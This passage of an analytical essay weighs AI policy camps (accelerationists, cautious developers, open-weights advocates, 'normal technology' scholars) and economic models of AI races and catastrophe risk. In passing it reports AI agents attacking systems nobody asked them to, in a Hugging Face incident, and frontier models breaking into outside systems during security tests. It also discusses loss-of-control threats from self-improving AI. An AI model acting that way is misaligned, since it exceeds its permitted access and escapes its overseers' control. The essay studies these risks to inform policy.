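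### Why the advocates of speed want the cautious camp to lose

Marc Andreessen has made the longest public case against the cautious camp. In his June 2023 essay on why AI will save the world, he divided the people who wanted rules into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of the panic (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The names come from America's ban on alcohol, which preachers demanded and smugglers profited from. Alexander's reply mostly doesn't answer this version of the complaint. A preacher can be entirely sincere and still make a smuggler rich, so the law has to be judged by its effects.

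Andreessen also thought that the Baptists were wrong. AI is mathematics and code which people own and control, he wrote, and the idea that it will develop a mind and decide to kill us is "a superstitious handwave". Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes the passage and adds that on this view an AI is no more likely to turn murderous than a toaster. Andreessen also complained that the people who fear AI never say what would prove them wrong. That complaint was fair in 2023, but later events have weakened the toaster comparison. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and they didn't have to be alive or hate anyone to do it.

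Andreessen's moral argument for speed is more serious. He argues that AI could save lives by speeding up medicine, so delay kills people. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder" (quoted in Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*). Amodei feels the harm of delay too. In his September essay, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

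The two camps disagree about the size of the danger, and rough arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose that about 60 million people die each year, that AI would prevent half of those deaths, and that an AI disaster would kall all 8 billion people alive. Delaying AI by a year would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points, since 0.4 percent of 8 billion is 32 million. Andreessen thinks the chance of disaster is already practically zero. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could reduce it greatly. Anyone who takes the survey's 10 percent seriously should find Amodei's view at least plausible, although a delay that nobody used for safety work would lose those lives without making AI safer.

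Andreessen's economic argument is that large companies can afford to obey rules that small ones can't. Fortune (2023) summarised his policy: companies, including the largest, should build AI as fast and aggressively as they like, but the government should stop them from designing rules that only they can meet. A year later, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and said American technological supremacy was as important as any other political cause. Their firm invests in start-ups, so they have an interest in saying this, but the worry is reasonable because, as Tan says, small companies find the cost of rules harder to absorb. Amodei's plan partly avoids the problem by applying only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which few start-ups can afford.

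In November 2026 Andreessen, speaking as co-leader of a task force that advises the Federal Reserve's chairman on jobs and productivity, told the Fed that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic effects. He argued that technology and media change quickly but health care, education and housing are "not legally allowed to have rapid change", so AI may destroy fewer jobs than people fear and add less growth than they hope (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). At the same event, the head of Providence, a large health system, said that AI which transcribes appointments was already saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

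The barriers Andreessen described to the Fed are mostly older rules about hospitals, schools and building, not AI safety rules. The two camps agree on some of the older rules. Amodei also worries that regulators will hold back the benefits of AI, and he wants faster approval of new drugs, with computer simulation replacing some animal tests. A government could follow both men on medicine and still have to choose between them on whether a frontier model should pass a safety test before release. Andreessen's warning about stagnation is therefore of little use to a lawmaker estimating the cost of Amodei's test.

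Sacks addressed that choice in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman called for slower progress. By then he had left his White House post and was chairing the President's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed giving them an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them form a cartel. He also opposed an approval process that replaced product liability, the rule that a maker pays for the harm its product does. Like Karpf, Sacks doubted that the outside evaluator METR was independent.

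Sacks's invitation to Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily is a good challenge to Amodei's sincerity, because a company that believes it is building something deadly can stop. As a plan, it is incomplete. Anthropic may be willing to stop only if OpenAI does too, and antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from making agreements like that to hold back a product. Sacks was inviting the companies to make a deal while refusing to make it legal. His invitation is also hard to reconcile with the argument from national advantage, because if slowing down hurts America, it hurts just as much when two companies do it voluntarily.

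On liability the two sides are closer than Sacks suggested, since Amodei has said that obeying a safety law should not protect a developer from being sued. They differ over whether to also require a test before release. Under Sacks's approach a company would release its model and pay for any damage afterwards, whereas under Amodei's a government could stop a model that failed the test. Relying on liability spares officials from having to predict which models are dangerous, but it works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. The choice between the camps is therefore real at least on testing before release, though this doesn't show how differently Anthropic and its rivals behave while neither policy is law.

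### China, and the mirror image

The advocates' last argument, which they now use most, is about China. In 2023 Wladawsky-Berger quoted Andreessen's version: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". When Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

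Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, agrees with Andreessen that the camps are real opponents but thinks the wrong one is winning. He sees accelerationism itself as the true threat. He calls the appeal to China a "self-serving con" and says it replaced the claim that delay is murder once the public began to worry about AI. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports limits on AI. The dangers he lists include lost jobs, harm to children, disinformation and surveillance as well as extinction, so his position doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

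Part of his case is about who profits. The loudest advocates of speed have money in AI, he writes, and the administration that warns about China has also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to it. The sales are awkward for the administration, since a government that feared losing this race would not normally sell its rival the chips it needs. But Sacks makes the same kind of argument about profit against Anthropic, and it has the same weakness here, since China could be a serious competitor even if the people who say so own shares in Nvidia.

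His better argument is that if America slows down, China will probably slow down too, because it will have less to copy. Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and much of their progress has come from distilling American models. A Chinese slowdown would remove much of the downside of pacing. But the argument depends on Chinese developers continuing to rely on American models, and Anthropic's own finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws suggests that they can get very close to the front. Companies that got close by copying may still be unable to lead. If they can lead, a slower America would let China pass, and the advocates of speed would be right about the downside of pacing.

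## The case that the dividing line is drawn in the wrong place

Some people accept that the disputes over AI are real but deny that the main one is between caution and speed. They would instead sort people by their views on whether to race to superintelligence at all, who should control powerful models, whether present harms or future catastrophes come first, or how unusual a technology AI is. Each of these divisions would group some people differently. A division is worth making if knowing which side someone is on helps predict what they will do.

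### Racing safely or not racing

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark draws the line within the cautious camp, saying that people who worry about AI safety have split in two. Camp A thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China. Its members therefore think it is better for their own company or country to build it. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because the result could be extinction, tyranny or the loss of human control.

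The two-camp picture groups Amodei with Tegmark and Yudkowsky, but Tegmark groups him with Altman, based on which public statements AI leaders have signed. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 warning about extinction. A second statement, in 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark invited the head of every American frontier developer to sign it, and none did.

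A missing signature is weaker evidence than Tegmark suggests. An OpenAI employee replied that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and that a ban would push developers to work in secret. Someone who had signed in 2023 liked the safety condition but was wary of letting polls settle the matter. Tegmark himself mentions a person at a top company who would have signed but feared for his career.

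Tegmark also says that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines. This distinction no longer fits Amodei. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that on 30 November Amodei asked for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei now wants binding law but still intends to build, so the two men differ on Tegmark's question about racing but not on whether regulation should be binding.

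Several readers objected that Tegmark was replacing one crude binary with another. One agreed the distinction was real but feared asking people to pick a side would turn an opinion into a group identity. Another pointed to climate change in the United States, where doubt grew even as the evidence mounted, because the question had become a matter of identity. A third answered that some disagreements really are conflicts, and compared Camp A to the statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer.

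Someone else proposed a Group C, for people who don't know whether anyone can make superintelligence safe or stop the race, and who want both efforts adequately funded. A critic called this group fake. A defender cited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has funded technical safety research and work that might lead to international agreements.

Whether Tegmark's choice is a false one depends on who is choosing. A donor can pay for both efforts, and a government can negotiate a treaty while funding safety research. But a company must either train its next model or not. It can go more slowly, as Anthropic is doing, but Camp B would still say it is racing.

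### Who should hold powerful models

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) worry that AI researchers are being pushed into supporting one of two bad outcomes. In one, a few frontier developers control the most powerful models under rules they helped write. In the other, anyone can download such models and nobody can enforce safeguards on them. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both fears legitimate.

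A public letter dated 24 July 2026 urged US officials not to restrict open models, at a time when they were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They came to include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. A dividing line based on this letter puts OpenAI and Google with Meta and leaves Anthropic by itself.

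*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter Microsoft published, concedes that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. But it argues that closed models can be breached too, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. Replying for Anthropic three days later, Amodei said the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He said that keeping American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about bad actors. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

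Amodei and the signatories disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks biology may favour the attacker, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population takes years. He would settle the question by testing both open and closed models for safety before release. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions", which leaves room for some tests, so the main dispute would begin when an open model failed one.

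OpenAI and Google also gave up little by signing. Both still depend on selling access to closed models, just as Anthropic does. A signature therefore shows what rules a company wants, but not how it will release its best models.

People on both sides of the line also fear concentrated power, but they disagree about whose power is most dangerous. Amodei's greatest worry is an authoritarian government that uses AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Huang and Zuckerberg worry about a small group of gatekeepers. Someone who fears both the Chinese government and Silicon Valley companies has no obvious side to join.

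Open weights may not spread control very far. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that training a frontier model takes data, talent and computing power that few organisations can afford. The public would still depend on whichever company chose to give a model away. They propose new nonprofit institutions that would do frontier research, train researchers and advise lawmakers, without publishing every secret. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but outsiders help decide whether it works.

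They admit that the frontier developers set out to be roughly this kind of institution before the cost of research made them adopt profit-seeking structures. Permanent funding from government, industry and philanthropists is meant to prevent a repeat. But Karpf's objection to Amodei's evaluators applies here too, because institutions partly funded by industry would be advising lawmakers about their own funders. Using only public money would avoid that problem but make the institutions depend on the government of the day.

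### Harm now or catastrophe later

Schneier on Security made a similar proposal in 2023, for a publicly directed AI project to counterbalance the companies. The essay's main subject, though, was a quarrel among people who wanted AI to be safer. It called one side "doomsayers", who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and named Hinton and Bengio among them. It called the other side "reformers", who were concerned with harm that was already happening: biased policing, hiring software that marked down women's résumés, and badly paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. The reformers included the writers Cathy O'Neil and Safiya Noble, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. (A third faction, the "warriors", talked about national security and competition with China.)

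The two-camp picture tends to put reformers on the cautious side because they want rules. The alternative dividing line puts them on the opposite side from Hinton, Bengio and Amodei, who remain among the cautious. Bender and Hanna belong with the reformers too.

Reformers often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the idea that when the public worries more about one risk, it must worry less about another. But Bender and Hanna's complaint depends on how lawmakers divide their time, which the experiments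 didn't measure.

The line between present and future harms has also blurred, because an AI escaping its developer's control, even briefly and on a small scale, is now a present harm. In 2023 the essay could describe the doomsayers' fears as sounding like science fiction. By the summer of 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests.

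The two sides still want different things done first. Preventing wrongful arrests requires rules for police departments, while preventing a runaway model requires rules for developers. But some remedies address both problems. The essay's proposals included more openness during AI development and holding companies accountable. Amodei, too, supports disclosure laws and liability. On those two measures, whether someone fears bias or extinction is a poor guide to how they would vote.

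### How unusual a technology AI is

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that doomers and boosters both make the mistake of treating AI as something like a separate species, which may become superintelligent and act on its own. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transform society but are still "normal" technologies in their sense.

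Amodei, Altman, Yudkowsky and Tegmark would all be on that opposite side, whatever they think about speed. Andreessen moves the other way, since the slow economic change he forecast to the Federal Reserve is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They argue that the economic effects of a new AI ability arrive much later than the ability itself, because companies first have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Bender and Hanna are harder to place because they doubt the technology itself, whereas Narayanan (2026) says "We're not AI skeptics" in *What will be left for us to work on?*.

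In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson treats whether AI is normal as the question underlying the whole debate. He largely accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without the years of reorganisation that a company may need. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but say their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society prepares.

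They therefore prefer resilience, or making society better able to withstand attacks, to keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. Controls on nuclear weapons partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that openly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay people to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. Both measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. They admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which needs money from Congress and cooperation between agencies.

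A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix software. Kapoor and Narayanan agree, and think voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare. They oppose what they call extraordinary intervention, which is a matter of degree and has three features: it acts on harm that people expect but have not yet seen, restricts someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Amodei's plan to let the government block a model that fails a test has the first two features, but it would not have the third if Congress passed it. The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026 appear to have all three.

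In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. Dan Williams offers one in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He points out that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and scale. A person can accept that AI will increasingly automate its own development and still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years. Views then fall along a continuum, with no natural place to divide it.

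Narayanan's recent statements leave more room for a middle position. In July 2026 he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In late September, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI was doing, he wrote that even if AI fully automated individual tasks, people would still do the work between them, which is hard to specify. That work keeps humans in control. A closed loop, in which AI develops its successor without people, could end that control, and Narayanan called it a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

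Amodei's proposed waiting period targets the same loop. The two men disagree about what kind of technology AI is and how soon it will transform society, but both would regulate the point at which AI starts to improve itself. They could still disagree about how strict the rule should be. Not everyone who distrusts the superintelligence story accepts the alternative view that AI is a normal technology. The education writer Audrey Watters, for example, gave a talk in November 2026 called *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

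### Where the lines put people

The table compares the four dividing lines with the usual two-camp picture. None of the lines sorts everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI are on the same side of Tegmark's line and the line about normal technology, but they split over the open-weights letter. Tegmark and Amodei agree on testing and on the size of the danger, but disagree about whether to build. Some entries are approximate because a person who rejects a question doesn't take a side on it.

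| | Usual camp | Race to superintelligence? | Open-weight models | Harm stressed | Is AI a normal technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Cautious | Yes, carefully | Test the most capable first | Future catastrophe | No |
| OpenAI (Altman) | Disputed | Yes | Signed the letter | Future catastrophe | No |
| Andreessen | Aggressive | Yes | Firm signed the letter | Cost of delay | Closer to yes |
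| Tegmark | Cautious | No | Safety approval first | Future catastrophe | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Neither | Doubt the premise | Wary of restrictions | Misuse and weak defences | Yes |
| Bender and Hanna | Neither | Reject the premise | No clear side | Present harms | Think it overhyped |

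## Whether competition overrides a developer's caution

The distinctions so far sort developers by what their leaders believe or want. Economists who model AI races usually ignore those differences. They assume that every developer has the same goals, that the first to finish wins a prize, and that danger grows with speed, then work out what each developer would do. If identical developers race even though they would all be better off if they all went slowly, then competition can cause a race without any developer being reckless. Some models produce that result and others don't, mostly because their assumptions differ about what rivals do when one developer slows down.

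### An early model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

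A team that trims its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It keeps trimming until the two effects balance. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, that happens at

safety = range of skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

with a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's working AI is as bad as a disaster. Suppose skill varies as widely as safety can and enmity is 1. Two teams then choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risks at all.

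Anthropic's bet on a careful leader and both camps' warnings about China imply some enmity in this sense. These fears may be justified, but in this model they make every team less careful.

In the model's example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know each other's skill, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. However, the teams choose their level of safety only once and cannot react to each other afterwards, and later models that let them react produce a different result.

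### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI developers. Gan imagines three identical developers, each dividing its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI more capable. The race starts when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. AI may escape human control along the way, and the risk is higher when it is more capable and improving faster. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces this risk, so in Gan's main case a developer that reaches the end later also gets there more safely.

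Slowing down delays arrival less than one might expect. Gan assumes that a developer which puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research arrives after 18 months. If it puts in x percent instead, it arrives after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket is about 1.83. At 50 percent, the square root is 1 and T is 18. At 25 percent, the square root is 1.41, so the right-hand side is 3.59 and T is 22.1. Halving the research share therefore adds about four months to T. One reason the delay isn't longer is that research has diminishing returns, since Gan assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the pace. The other is that total computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that takes longer has more of it for the later stages.

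Suppose one of the developers is deciding whether to finish a month sooner. It would gain in two ways. Its business would pay off earlier, which Gan counts as worth 0.25 percent of what the developer expects to get from the race. It would also have better odds of winning the prize, which is commercial leadership, and this is worth another 2.5 percent. The cost is extra danger. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but the developer counts only the loss of its own, a third of the total. So it will accept a month's delay only if the danger to the whole industry falls by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. (Gan adds up danger month by month, and 8.3 percent means that this sum falls by 0.083. A sum of 0.12 is roughly an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.)

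If a common rule makes all three developers slow down together, nobody's odds of winning the prize change. The industry as a whole stands to lose all three companies, so a month's delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the danger by only 0.25 percent. The best common rule cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, so the developers arrive after 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

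Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The 75 percent is not an estimate of the real danger. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and adjusts how strongly the prize rewards a head start until they do. The model therefore shows how attractive the prize must be if real developers race that fast, and how much they would slow down under a common rule, but it cannot show that they will race that fast.

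Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The best common rule reduces that chance to about 4 percent, and the formula above gives an arrival time of roughly 48 months. The benefit is smaller but still large. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan also cites, give typical estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers in the model would race at least as hard as Gan assumes even without a prize, because they are impatient and ignore each other's losses.

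In the 75 percent case, by contrast, the race depends on both the prize and the developers' disregard for each other's losses. If speed no longer helped a developer win the prize, the research share would fall to 0.33 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent. If each developer took into account the full danger from its own research but still wanted the prize, they would fall to 3.1 percent and 33 percent, respectively. A government could therefore slow this race greatly by making the prize less valuable or by making developers pay for the danger they impose on one another.

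### When only one developer slows down

Some critics of the two-camp picture argue that one company's restraint achieves nothing because a rival will supply whatever it withholds. Gan tests a similar claim by cutting one developer's research share to 0.06 percent and letting the other two respond. The table compares the result with other policies. The approximate arrival times come from the formula above.

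| Policy in Gan's model | Research share | Months to arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% for the other two | About 20 for the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety, with no speed limit | 75% | About 16 | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

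One developer's restraint reduces the danger by 18 percentage points, about 27 percent of what the best common rule achieves. Gan stresses how small this reduction is, but it is not negligible given that only one developer in three has slowed down. The other two also slow down slightly, rather than speeding up to take its place.

Both parts of this result depend on assumptions. Rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a developer keeps if it loses. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between these responses. The bigger assumption is that each developer creates a third of the danger. If the other two had not slowed down at all, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because one source of danger had nearly disappeared. If only the most advanced AI in the world is dangerous,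 a developer that stops while its rivals continue removes almost none of the danger, and the critics are much closer to being right.

How much Anthropic's restraint achieves depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A company that keeps its own models from escaping control removes one possible source of disaster whatever its rivals do, but declining to build a model prevents much less if the danger is that someone else will build it.

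Adding developers makes the race worse. In Gan's model, the research share is 11 percent with two developers, 50 percent with three, and the maximum of 95 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though they should expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. These results count against founding another frontier developer to make the field safer, as Anthropic's founders did, unless the newcomer is much more careful than the rest. However, the paper also finds that a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances.

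Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety checks that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so each developer gains as much from hurrying as before, and the race doesn't slow down. The checks could still reduce the danger by making developers devote more computing power to safety. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but developers use some of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent.

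That is a slightly bigger reduction than one developer gets by almost stopping its research, so an agreement that doesn't address speed could still be valuable. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to spend 25 percent on safety, and Gan doesn't model how well the Accord's checks work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that there is little evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

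More surprisingly, developers in the model also slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them publish their capability findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so the prize no longer gives them a reason to rush. This offers only limited support for open-weight models, because a company that releases a model's weights months after training it, and keeps its methods secret, still gets a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

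### When selfish firms slow down

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so", he said. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and point out that competition and coordination are separate problems. A firm wants to continue whatever its rival does when the danger is low compared with the profits, but when the danger is high it wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

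*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, examines how far firms can solve the coordination problem without a government. In the model, two firms care only about their own profits. They can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as the more capable firm doesn't get ahead of that knowledge. If it does, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

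Suppose that racing, rather than keeping to the safe pace, adds 20 percent a year to a firm's profits, while a rival's racing takes away 15 percent. If both firms race, each gains 5 percent a year. The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is once they exceed the safe pace.

If the risk is below 5 percent a year, the firms race. They earn more than enough money by racing together to compensate for the danger, so neither would keep a promise to go slowly.

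Between 5 and 20 percent a year, the two firms may either race or pace themselves. Both would be better off pacing themselves, but if one expects the other to race regardless, slowing down gives it only a short period of safety before its rival catches up, and that isn't worth the lost growth. Either outcome can therefore last once both firms expect it.

If the risk is above 20 percent a year, all-out racing cannot last. The leader slows down while its rival is still going at full speed, because even a short period of safety is worth more than the growth.

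The firms in this model pace themselves because a disaster would ruin them too, even though none of them is altruistic and no government forces them to. In the middle range, however, firms that would all prefer to be careful may still race because each expects the others to.

Pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up before both continue at the safe speed. Amodei wants developers to slow down without the United States losing its lead. But if China were the second player in this model, it would stop racing only once it had caught up.

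Firms find it harder to pace themselves if they can hide what they are doing. Suppose competitors see a model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it, and the safe pace is half of full speed. A firm could secretly race for six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. By the time its rival noticed and began racing too, the lead would be permanent. In the middle range, firms can therefore pace themselves only if the delay is short enough. Whatever the delay, they can always do so above the upper limit and never below the lower one.

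In Fudenberg and Koh's model, Amodei's embedded evaluators would be useful even if, as Karpf objects, they cannot punish anyone. They would only have to tell competitors how advanced a developer's unreleased models are, because the threat of a renewed race would act as the deterrent. Karpf's doubts about the evaluators' independence still apply.

*Racing to Ruin* models how trust affects whether two rival firms stop racing. A firm that stops cannot start again, it takes time to notice that a rival has stopped, and each firm suspects that the other may never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is middling, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh also find that detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can backfire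 when trust is middling, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has done so.

The two-camp picture could help cause the race it describes. A developer that believes its rival is a true accelerationist has little reason to stop first, even if the rival would gladly have followed. Huang and Zuckerberg may be more willing to slow down than their reputations suggest, but a cautious developer can find out only by testing this.

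Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about high danger. If a rival is about to deploy a powerful AI that may ruin everyone, a developer that deploys first faces the same risk of ruin as one that waits, but may win the prize. Because the risk is the same either way, making the ruin worse doesn't discourage anyone from deploying. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations in which developers deploy even though they should expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In Tan's account, smaller disasters would not serve as a warning, because the winner would still take everything.

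Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and that second place is worth almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can respond and both firms can earn money, which is closer to how AI companies compete today. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large businesses, and neither went bankrupt when the other released a better model. Tan's assumptions may fit a race between governments better, if the winner could gain lasting military control.

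Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, or having them share the prize. Nobody could sue after extinction, but Tan replies that small and large disasters have the same cause, an AI that doesn't do what its developer intended. Tan argues that a developer that fears paying for small disasters will therefore also guard against large ones. That will work only to the extent that the same precautions prevent both.

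### People playing the race

Models show what perfectly calculating developers would do, but people may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a £2 bonus, which was split in a tie.

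Only a player who won the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the number of times the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people and included 338 in the main analysis. The results did not support the hypotheses they had registered before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players in both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people who accepted bigger risks in a separate gambling task to play the race differently, but found no clear sign of this. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and its players chose Unsafe more often, about 64 percent of the time.

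The payoffs may explain why the risk mattered so little. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and your rival always plays Safe. If you also play Safe every round, you tie and earn £1.18. If you play Unsafe once, you win the race. Even in the 90 percent group, that one move adds only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and your expected earnings rise to about £1.99. But if you both always play Unsafe in that group, you each earn about £0.14 on average.

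When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players imitated their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that one company's carelessness spreads to others. However, nobody had predicted the pattern, and in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, the effect narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The two players also respond to each other throughout the game, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

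The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that people take more risks when they fall behind. The effect appears mainly when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. A simpler version gives weak evidence that players who are ahead take slightly more risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han admit that the game leaves out harm to anyone but the player who took the risk, so it doesn't test Gan's idea that developers race partly because they ignore one another's losses. The players also risked only a few pounds, whereas a chief executive answers to investors, regulators and staff. Han had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, though the failed hypotheses don't suggest that he was trying to please it. Replacing the human players with AI models is unlikely to help, since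 *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models play more extreme strategies than people do in races of this kind.

### When a developer cares about other people

In most of these models, every developer has the same aims. These models can therefore show that incentives are enough to cause a race between identical developers, but not that real developers are identical. Anyone who concludes from them that Anthropic and Meta must behave alike is already assuming that the two companies have the same aims.

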